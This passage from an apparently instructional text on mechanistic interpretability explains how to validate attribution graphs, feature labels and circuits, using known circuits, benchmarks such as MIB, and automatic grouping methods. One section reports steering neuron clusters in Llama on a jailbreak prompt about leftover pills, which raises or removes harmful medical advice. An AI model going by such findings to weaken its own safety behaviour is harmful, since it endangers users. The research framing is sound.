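We can be most certain of a network's circuit when someone built the network to contain it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, and InterpBench, a benchmark of more realistic transformers with known circuits. The XOR network from the previous section is another example, and the CLT got its circuit wrong. However, these networks are small and artificial, so a method that works on them may still fail on a real language model.

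Most known circuits in real language models were found by activation patching. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. This tests the original model directly, but the resulting circuits may be incomplete. A circuit's score can also depend heavily on how the ablation is done, as we saw with the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names. If a graph doesn't match such a circuit, the error may therefore be in the circuit.

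The weakest reference is another team's attribution graph of the same behaviour. If two teams get the same result with separate code, it probably isn't due to a bug or one team's choices. But if both trained their transcoders in the same way, both graphs may contain the same mistake.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", where a sensible answer is a number above 32. They found MLP neurons that together raise the scores of years after the start year and lower the scores of earlier ones.

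Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* looked for the same mechanism with a CLT of 589,824 features. The researchers chose this task because its circuit relies heavily on MLPs, which are the part of the model that transcoders replace. They built a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten likeliest answers. They then measured how much each feature contributes directly to the score of every possible end year:

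contribution = a · (Σ d(ℓ)) · u

Here a is the feature's activation, the sum runs over its decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to, and u is the vector the model uses to compute that year's score. Repeating this for about 100 start years gives a grid for each feature, which can be compared with the grids Hanna, Liu and Variengien made for neurons.

The graph recovers the outline of the circuit. Its features are concentrated on the path from the "11" in 1711 to the last token, and the most influential ones promote large numbers over small ones. Individually, though, many of the features look unlike the neurons:

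| Start years for which the feature contributes | End years it promotes |
|---|---|
| Most, with little difference between them | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 06 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low years, even those before the start year |
| Odd years | Even years |

The neurons' contributions clearly depend on the start year, whereas the feature in the first row would promote 62 even if the war had started in 1790. The features in the second and third rows are more like entries in a lookup table. The last feature seems to have little to do with comparing numbers, yet it had the sixth-strongest edge to the answer "20". In ordinary text, it fires most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons".

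The two findings may be compatible. Features that each cover a few start years could add up to a general greater-than rule, but Goodfire examined them one at a time. Adding the features' grids together and comparing the total with the model's scores would help show whether they do.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien also chose their components using statistics from many prompts, whereas Goodfire selected features on a single prompt. A feature that promotes every year above 15 is useful after 1711, so it ranks highly on that prompt even though it would promote many wrong years after 1790. Goodfire suggests that combining scores over several prompts might remove some of the distracting features. Until someone tries this, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the CLT and how much from the choice of prompt.

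### What several groups reproduced

In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath published their joint account with researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. By then, several teams had written their own code for the method. The circuit-tracer library supported Gemma 2 2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI had released a second library, and Goodfire had an internal version. People had built more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

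The teams reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs generally made sense and showed both expected and unexpected mechanisms, although some features were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. They could not reproduce everything on small models, which often have simpler behaviours and mechanisms than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nobody had yet reproduced attention tracing on an open model.

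This is good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic and on other models. It is weaker evidence that the graphs are faithful, because the teams froze attention and trained sparse transcoders, just as Anthropic had. The neuron-based graph of the Dallas question, described earlier, is a better check because it shows the same steps without using a transcoder.

Another check of this kind concerns line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire at particular character positions within a line, which helps the model predict when the line will end. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked for similar features at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B and found eight with clear peaks. Seven of them closely followed the activity of a single neuron, so the pattern is present in the model itself rather than introduced by the transcoder.

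### Addition: 36 + 59

The graph for addition agrees with one earlier explanation and conflicts with another. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered "95". To label the features, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid. A feature for one of the two numbers appears as a stripe, a feature for the total as a diagonal, and a feature for final digits as evenly spaced points.

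In the graph, the calculation follows parallel paths. In the ones-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, labelled "_6 + _9", which promotes totals ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the total with low or moderate precision. For example, features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead to a feature for totals of about 92. The paths then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

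There is a mathematical reason why the graph needs features for combinations such as "_6 + _9". Before its threshold applies, a feature's input h is a sum of separate terms for the two numbers. It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If a feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is more than twice the threshold. At least one term on the right side must then be above the threshold, so the feature also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So a feature that reads the two numbers directly can't detect every pair that adds up to 5 without also firing on other pairs. Detecting only the pairs that add up to 5 requires an intermediate step, which the combination features provide.

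The researchers then tested the graph by steering each group of features at −1. Suppressing either ones-digit input shut down the whole ones-digit path but left the features for a total of about 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the low-precision inputs had the opposite effect. This is strong evidence for separate paths because the researchers could not have disrupted each one without the other if both were part of a single chain.

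The changes in the answer are less informative. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would go wrong while the tens digit survived, but it didn't predict which digit would appear. When the researchers suppressed the "_6" features, the model confidently answered 98. That would fit the model adding 9 to itself, which gives 18, and keeping the 8. But by the same logic, suppressing "_9" should have made it add 6 to itself and answer 92, and it answered 91. Quoting only the 98 would make the graph seem more precise than it is.

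These results agree well with earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied individual neurons and concluded that language models add with a "bag of heuristics". In their account, many rough rules about the size of a number or its remainder each favour certain answers, and the right answer gets the most support. The CLT features include the same types of rule, at high and low precision. The researchers knew the earlier account and borrowed its plotting method, so this wasn't a blind test, but the CLT wasn't trained specifically to find such rules.

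### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark had reached a different conclusion in 2025. They found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line for size with circles on which numbers repeat at regular intervals. On the circle with period 10, for example, each step of 1 turns the representation by 36°. The model can then add two numbers by adding their angles. A number ending in 6 is at 216° and one ending in 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5.

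Attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one operation for all pairs of digits, but the graphs have separate features for different combinations. In their part of the joint account, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way, because training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not for preserving how numbers are arranged relative to one another. A transcoder could give the right output for every sum without showing what the sums have in common.

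Newer work on Llama-3.1-8B suggests the two accounts are more similar than they seem. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces addition to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Ablating them reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%.

The 28 neurons each have a simple repeating pattern, and they fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with the same period, and its neurons' contributions add up to an arrow pointing to the right total on that circle. So the circles exist, and a small set of neurons computes positions on them. Two of the neurons deal only with whether the total is odd or even. When the researchers ablated just these two, probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbours.

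In three open transcoders for the same model, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found features that closely matched these neurons. Ablating those features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The transcoders also had features that resembled the neurons less closely and had much weaker effects. The paper considers these weaker features artifacts of training. When a transcoder appears to have broken up a circle, it may therefore help to check first which features have strong effects, since some of the fragments may not matter.

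### When two tested accounts conflict

The two accounts can disagree even though researchers have supported both with interventions on real models, because each intervention tests only part of an account. Both accounts hold that the model tracks the last digit separately from the rough size of the total. Suppressing "_6" tests that shared claim, but not whether the model looks up the answer to 6 + 9 or computes it by rotation.

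Separating the two accounts requires a prediction on which they differ. If the model uses a lookup table, it should have a component that matters for 6 + 9 but not for 8 + 7, although both sums end in 5. If it adds by turning, ablating a component should affect a regular pattern of totals across the whole range, as ablating the odd and even neurons did. Both accounts should also be tested on the same model. The lookup features in the 36 + 59 graph come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 28 neurons come from Llama, so each account could be right about its own model.

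The architecture may matter too. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities computed from its input, so the argument about 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 doesn't apply to Llama itself, though it still applies to an ordinary transcoder trained on Llama. The transcoder may therefore need a lookup step that the model doesn't need.

When a graph misses some geometry, the geometric account may still be wrong, because the model may not use that geometry for the computation. Llama also represents the months of the year in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it works out "six months after August" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14, with the same neurons it uses for ordinary addition, and then converting 14 to February. It doesn't do the addition by moving six places round the circle. When they copied the intermediate result into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to answer with the number 14,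 and never with a month.

For now, the graph of 36 + 59 is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the ones digit and for size, but much weaker evidence that the model stores a table of digit pairs.

### Scoring circuits against benchmarks

Comparing one graph with one known circuit leaves a lot to judgement, so researchers have built benchmarks that assign scores. The best known is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Its circuit track covers 12 combinations of six tasks and four models. Each method being tested ranks the model's components by importance. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, replaces the activations of the rest with those from a different prompt, and measures faithfulness at each size. Faithfulness is the ratio defined in the first section, so a value of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly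 as the full model does. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place on the leaderboard with an average of 5.6, ahead of 1.95 for the runner-up. Scores this high mean that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, which can happen if a method leaves out components that push against that answer. Such a circuit is useful for finding what promotes the answer, but it misrepresents the balance in the model between components that promote the answer and those that oppose it.

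Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and also point out that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25, only because faithfulness rises to 1 once the circuit includes the whole model.

MIB's other metric, CMD, measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's in either direction, so a circuit that overshoots scores worse. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared a new method with Matryoshka Attribution on all 12 combinations, using circuits made of whole components. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. The sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations was 9.1 for the new method and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, out of a perfect 12. CMD is the better measure of whether a circuit behaves like the model.

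### Can benchmarks score a feature graph?

MIB can't score an attribution graph directly. Arora and colleagues point out that its circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLPs, which are much larger than features. All the features in a layer would count as one MLP, so a graph with a "California" feature in place of a "Texas" one could get the same score as a correct graph. An ordinary attribution graph also has no nodes for attention heads.

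Arora, Acharya and colleagues added neurons and sparse-autoencoder features to the benchmark, which brings it closer to testing feature graphs. They treat the autoencoder's error as a component with its own score, much like an error node. Their work shows that researchers can rank features by how well they preserve a behaviour. But the test covers a whole task rather than one prompt, and it doesn't check whether the edges between features are right.

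The feature circuit that people read can be much less faithful than the one that gets a good score. About 100 features explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Planted circuits could provide a stricter test because the right answer is known, but someone would first have to train a transcoder on each test network and decide which features correspond to which planted components. Even then, the existing benchmarks would test only part of an attribution graph, which is meant both to locate a circuit and to explain what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* notes that Tracr, its larger successor TracrBench and InterpBench have all been used to test only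 whether a method can locate a circuit.

### A known circuit can lose to a worse one

Planted circuits can also test faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten networks from InterpBench and four circuits that earlier work had found in language models, including the greater-than circuit. They made same-size variants of each circuit by swapping some of its components for others. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the one with the better faithfulness score also matched the full model's answers more often on new prompts.

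The faithfulness score was often higher for the worse of two circuits. On the greater-than task, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when the researchers replaced the missing activations with values from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they set them to zero. In one InterpBench network, a variant scored higher than the planted circuit in 71.7% of comparisons that used zeros, although these variants matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The score also misranked circuits found by four automatic search methods. On the language-model tasks, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even without zeros.

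Geng and colleagues' explanation is that ablation gives the circuit's components inputs they would never get in the intact model, and that some wrong circuits perform better on those inputs than the right one. To test this, they took 100 cases in which the worse circuit scored higher and restored selected signals from the intact model. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them.

Their measure of the better circuit also ablates everything outside the circuit, using values from other prompts, so it isn't neutral. Some of the smaller disagreements may come from comparing probabilities with final answers. But the results with zero ablation are too large to be explained that way, and they are a good reason not to rely on zero ablation alone when choosing between explanations.

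### Why overlap isn't faithfulness

Instead of running a circuit, we could count how many of its nodes also appear in the known one. The usual measure is the number of shared nodes divided by the number of nodes in either circuit:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Overlap is easy to compute, and researchers had often used it to judge methods for finding circuits. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, showed why it can mislead. They studied edge attribution patching, a fast method whose circuits were known to share many nodes with circuits found by hand. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, its circuits didn't preserve the behaviour at all until they had 1,000 connections. The other methods they tested avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP, which is essential for the task.

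The example shows that the main weakness of overlap is counting every node equally. A circuit that contains 19 of the 20 right nodes has an overlap of 0.95, but it may not work at all if everything passes through the missing node.

Overlap is also the same in both directions, whereas two circuits can differ in how faithful each is on the other's task. The researchers compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other gems", and found a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86, but the correlation is least useful at moderate overlap, where a researcher most needs help.

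Low overlap doesn't show that a circuit is wrong either. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed the circuit for choosing between two names as Pythia models trained, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Different attention heads took over some of the roles, but the algorithm stayed the same. Two attribution graphs may similarly describe the same mechanism with different features, especially if they come from different transcoders. It is therefore better to compare what the nodes do, how strongly they are connected and what happens when they are ablated than to count matching names.

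### From known cases to new ones

Circuits are usually known because they were easy to find, since researchers choose tasks that a small model can do, with short prompts and one clear answer. The greater-than task was especially favourable to a CLT because its circuit relies on MLPs. Success on that task gives little reason to expect success on tasks that depend on where the model attends, which the graph does not explain.

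Some evidence suggests that known circuits carry over to other models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found circuits for four tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithms they examined were similar across sizes, although larger models used more components. This supports applying what researchers learn about a task in a small model to the same task in a larger one. All four tasks were simple enough for small models, however, so the results don't support extending findings from easy tasks to hard ones.

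A graph is also easier to read when the circuit is already known. Goodfire's researchers hand-picked features that were relevant to greater-than and had a clear or interesting meaning. When a behaviour is unexplained, nobody can tell in advance which of a hundred features are relevant, and a plausible selection may be wrong. A fairer test would give the graph to someone who doesn't know the established circuit, ask them to write an explanation, and then compare that explanation with the circuit.

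Researchers can also choose a known case that resembles the new one. Before relying on a graph for a three-step geography question, it would make sense to test the same model and transcoder on a two-step question whose steps have already been confirmed by interventions. The two cases should involve similar amounts of attention and have similar shares of error nodes at the important steps. If the graph for the known case misses a step, the graph for the harder question is likely to fail at a similar point.

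## Checking that labels and groupings hold up

An attribution graph becomes an explanation only when someone names its features and sorts them into groups. The names and groups can be wrong even if every edge is right. Suppose a researcher puts the Dallas features and the Texas features into one group called "Texas places". The diagram then shows a single step from "Texas places" to "Austin", which hides the step from city to state.

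### How features get their labels

To label a feature, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the texts on which it fires most strongly, the output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and the features it connects to in the graph. Early and late features are usually the easiest to label, and late ones get labels such as "say Austin". The more abstract features in the middle layers take more work. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

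All of this evidence has limits. The texts that activate a feature most strongly don't show which texts leave it inactive. The list of tokens a feature promotes covers only its direct path to the output, so the list can mislead when the feature works mainly through other features. The labels of neighbouring features rest on the same kinds of evidence, so one wrong label can lead to another.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader misses by looking only at the text around the word where a neuron fires. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier word more than half the time.

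### What addition revealed

For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels against every possible input, using the plots of all 10,000 sums described earlier. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given the same features based on ordinary texts. For example, they had mistaken a "_6 + _9" feature, which fires when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, for a "sum ends in 5" feature.

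This mistake is easy to make because the next number in the text does end in 5 whenever this feature fires. But it removes the intermediate step from the explanation, so the model seems to find the last digit directly.

The researchers also struggled to tell apart features for rough sizes on different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but only because those inputs were common in the sample texts. The researchers expect labels to be worse when nobody can list all the inputs, as with dozens of slightly different features for refusing a request.

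### Testing a label on new texts

When a full list of inputs isn't available, a researcher can still test a label as a prediction:

1. Write the label as a rule that someone else could apply to a new text.
2. Collect new texts that fit the rule, with as much variety as possible.
3. Collect near misses, which differ from fitting texts in one respect and on which the feature should stay silent.
4. Run the model on both sets and record the hit rate (the share of fitting texts on which the feature fires) and the silence rate (the share of other texts on which it doesn't).

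Addition shows why both rates matter. Suppose a feature fires whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which is true of 200 of the 10,000 sums. Three possible labels would score as follows:

| Label | Sums that fit | Hit rate | Silence rate on all other sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum ends in 5 | 1,000 | 20% | 100% |
| One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 36 + 59, in either order | 2 | 100% | 98% |

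The first label is too broad, as its low hit rate shows. The last is far too narrow but looks almost perfect, because the feature doesn't fire on most other sums anyway. Testing near misses such as 46 + 59 would reveal the problem, since the feature fires on all of them. On random web pages, almost any label would get a high silence rate because most features rarely fire.

For a "Texas" feature, texts that fit the label might mention Houston or the Lone Star State without using the word "Texas". Near misses might mention Oklahoma, Southern food or a person called Dallas.

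Features labeled "say X" are often inactive in some of the contexts where the model says X. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model writes the word, and the features were narrower in larger transcoders. A "say X" label also describes the feature's effect on the output, which requires an intervention to test.

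### How features become supernodes

One reason to group features is that they can be narrow. In the acronym graph described earlier, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters on that prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later features.

The researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features. They group features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to affect later features in the same direction. A member may have other meanings, as long as it plays the right role on the prompt. For example, their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy".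 They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

Being able to group features in different ways is useful, but it also lets researchers choose the grouping that best supports the explanation they prefer. It is safer to fix the groups before running any interventions and to check whether the explanation holds under other reasonable groupings.

Because edge weights add up, the direct effect of supernode S on supernode T is

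W(S→T) = Σ A(s→t), summed over every s in S and every t in T

To get the weight of the arrow from one group to another, we add up all the edges from members of the first group to members of the second. As a made-up example, if two Dallas features have edges of 2.0 and 0.5 to one Texas feature and 1.0 and −0.5 to another, the arrow from the Dallas group to the Texas group has a weight of 2.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 3.0.

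Because the edges between groups are summed, edges of +2.0 and −2.0 cancel, and two strongly connected groups can appear unconnected. The diagram also omits edges between members of the same group, as in the "Texas places" example. Larger groups tend to have heavier arrows because there are more edges to add.

To find these problems, which label tests on individual features won't reveal, a researcher can check the signs of the edges for each feature in the group and then ablate the features one at a time. If one feature accounts for the group's whole effect, the group's label should describe that feature, and the others may not belong.

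### ADAG: grouping features by what they do

Grouping by hand can take a researcher one or two hours per graph, so several teams have tried to automate it. In April 2026, Arora and colleagues released ADAG, which works on the neuron graphs described earlier. For a neuron with activation m, it computes two profiles on each prompt:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = m · ∂logitⱼ/∂m

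Here xᵢ is the embedding of a token in the prompt. The first profile estimates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. Both include indirect effects, so they can capture distant influences that the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and the list of promoted tokens miss.

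ADAG compares two neurons' input profiles and output profiles separately, using cosine similarity. It sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b), which is zero if either similarity is zero. So two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get a combined similarity of zero. ADAG averages these scores over prompts, and a clustering algorithm then groups the neurons, although a person chooses the number of groups. With 64 clusters on questions about state capitals, almost no pairs of neurons within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs when using k-means, a standard clustering method.

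One language model then describes each cluster, and another tries to predict the cluster's profile from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. For eight hand-made groups in the Dallas circuit, the scores averaged:

| Description of | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Effects on the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

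The language model had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of its 20 descriptions for each group. This kind of score penalises a description that predicts activity in the wrong places. But the second model predicts activity on the same prompts that the first model used to write the description, and those prompts all ask the same kind of question. A high score therefore doesn't show that the description would hold on new texts or near misses.

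### When a label contradicts the intervention

Arora and colleagues also steered the clusters, which lets us check some labels against what the neurons do. On the Dallas question, switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, as expected from its label.

Their results on a jailbreak are more mixed. In this prompt, a hurried user complains about ridiculous advice and asks about five leftover pills, and Llama sometimes gives harmful medical advice. Without steering, it did so in 28% of 50 responses. The table shows the rate after the researchers switched off or doubled each cluster:

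| Cluster label | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |

The first cluster behaves as its label suggests. But doubling the "safety refusal trigger" cluster more than doubled the rate of harmful advice, when its label suggests the rate should fall. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, when its label suggests the rate should rise. Doubling also made more of the responses incoherent, so the doubling results are less reliable, but the 0% result doesn't have this problem. These two labels may describe when the neurons are active, but they poorly describe what the neurons do.

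Addition gave a similar result. For 18 + 24, ADAG found a cluster labelled "sums near 42", which was indeed active mainly when the total was about 40 or 140. Yet the model gave 42 a probability of 93.8% with the cluster switched off and 89.1% with it doubled. Switching off or doubling any other single cluster didn't change the answer either. Other clusters may compensate, so this doesn't prove that the label is wrong, but the intervention doesn't support it.

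### Probe prompting: watching a feature across prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a revision of a November 2025 paper, come closer to the test on new texts. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five probe prompts about them. The method records where each feature fires on the probes, then uses fixed rules to assign it a role:

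- A dictionary feature peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes.
- A concept feature peaks on several related words.
- A relationship feature fires weakly across much of the text.
- A "say X" feature is in a later layer and peaks on small words such as "is" or "the" near the word it promotes.

A single prompt isn't enough to label a feature. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B fires only on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it could be a feature for that word. On the probes it also fires on "the" and "as", and in each case the next word is "capital", so the method labels it "say capital". Features with the same role and label form a supernode.

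To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the 49 states other than Texas, suppressed the groups for each state, and amplified the groups for Texas. The answer changed to Austin for 40 states, compared with 38 when they used hand-made groups for Texas. They counted a swap as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, so both figures are somewhat generous. The automatic diagram for Texas has 458 features, while the hand-made one has only 21. A successful swap shows that a group as a whole can redirect the answer, but many of its members could still have the wrong label.

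The probes are all variations that include the concept of interest. Birardi and Paulo suggest near-miss probes as future work and expect them to distinguish better between features. They also set their thresholds by hand and haven't measured how much the groups depend on those thresholds.

### Language models as annotators

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest to groups in batches, and finally merges groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

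The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
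| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

These figures compare how recognisable the groups are. They don't measure whether people and the language model group the same features together, which is a stricter form of agreement.

The test on texts is the fairer comparison, and the methods score about the same on it. The feature test favours the automatic method, because a language model matches descriptions to groups that another language model formed from the same kind of descriptions. The wrong options in that test also come from features that were left ungrouped. When the automatic method has sorted the whole graph, these are mostly features it classed as irrelevant, so they may be easy to rule out.

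On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the graph contained the right features but the method missed them, and in the third the graph didn't contain them. Ablating the groups lowered the probability of the right answer, which is good evidence that they matter. However, GPT-5 mini had the question in its prompt when it labeled the groups, so it could have gotten "Texas" from the mention of Dallas. Its instructions were to name groups from the feature descriptions, but a stricter test would hide the question.

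Patel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what these scores don't measure. They ran the method on about 200 addition prompts, which produced 1,885 groups, and used a language model to sort the groups' names. Only 12 names referred to any step of the arithmetic. Most described a digit or symbol in the prompt, or the output of numbers in general. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. A group called "digit tokens" is easy to recognise and may be correctly labelled, but it doesn't explain how the model adds.

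### A well-formed graph can still be false

A graph can also look convincing because it has long paths and many connections. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied whether a graph's shape is related to whether the model's answer is correct. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. The researchers built graphs for Llama 3 8B Instruct from 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages. They merged all the features at each token, so the graphs show influence between tokens and have no feature labels to check.

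In this May 2026 study, the graphs of correct answers had more activity in the middle layers, longer paths and more connections, and they relied less on a single central node. A classifier trained on the graphs predicted whether an answer was correct about 11.5% more accurately, on average, than the model did when asked to judge its own answer.

Guo and colleagues call correct answers "faithful", based on another language model's judgement of the answers. These labels don't show whether a graph is mechanistically faithful, meaning that its steps match those of the model being studied. Suppose that model wrongly answers "Houston" to the Dallas question because it associates the two cities. A graph with one short path from Dallas to Houston would be shallow but mechanistically faithful. If the model correctly answers "Austin" by way of Texas but the transcoder misses that step, the graph is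 unfaithful despite the correct answer.

The classifier could work even if many of the graphs were false. For example, confusing passages might cause the model to answer wrongly and the transcoder to reconstruct poorly, which could leave gaps in the graph. The gaps would then help predict errors without showing how the model made them. Depth also depends on the kind of transcoder.

Guo and colleagues did intervene on the model. They strengthened attention within the question in early layers, weakened early attention to the documents, and strengthened the question's influence on the answer in later layers. Accuracy on 667 questions with a mix of useful and distracting passages rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This suggests their diagnosis is useful, but it doesn't test the paths in any particular graph. Testing a path would require changing a word or feature on it and checking whether the next step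 changes as the graph predicts.

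## Measuring agreement between the graphs of related prompts

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in their part of Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's joint account, compare it to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. People usually want to make the general claim, though. Someone who presents the Dallas graph wants to say how the model finds state capitals, or at least how it answers this question when it is worded differently.

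The natural way to check consistency is to build graphs for related prompts and see whether the same explanation recurs. The overlap between graphs is easy to compute but also easy to misread. Two graphs can share many features just because their prompts share many words, or share almost none even though the model took the same steps.

### Building a prompt family

A useful family changes one thing at a time. For the Dallas question, it might look like this:

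| Prompt | Answer | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is | Austin | (the original) |
| Fact: the state containing Dallas has its capital in | Austin | The fact and most of the words |
| Dallas lies in a state governed from | Austin | The fact |
| Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is | Sacramento | The wording |
| The South by Southwest festival takes place in | Austin | The answer |
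| The opposite of "small" is | large | Nothing |

If the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the Texas features should appear in the first three graphs, on a path that starts at "Dallas". In the Oakland graph, California features should replace them. The festival prompt helps identify features that merely accompany the word "Austin", and the last prompt helps identify features that appear in almost any graph. It is best to write down these expectations before building the graphs, since nearly any pattern of overlap can look sensible afterwards.

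The third prompt is a harder test than the second, which reuses most of the original's words. If all the prompts in a family are light rewordings of one another, their graphs will agree closely whatever the model does.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) has an unusually clean design of this kind because it uses Serbian, which is written in two alphabets. The same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and Latin letters differs only in script, while Serbian and Russian versions in Cyrillic differ in language but not in script. Paraphrases vary the wording, and the last comparison is between sentences that share only their meaning. The paper compares sparse autoencoder features at the final token rather than whole graphs, but the same design would work for graphs.

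The researcher should check that the model gives the expected answer to every prompt before tracing any graphs. If it completes the third prompt with "Washington", the graph for that prompt explains a different behaviour, so a low overlap with the original graph is not evidence for or against the original.

### Matching features when the words move

A node in an attribution graph is a feature at a particular token, so researchers have to decide what counts as the same node in two graphs. "Dallas" comes near the end of the original prompt but is the first word of the third one. If nodes had to match in position as well as feature, these two prompts' graphs would share no Dallas nodes even if the same features fired on the word.

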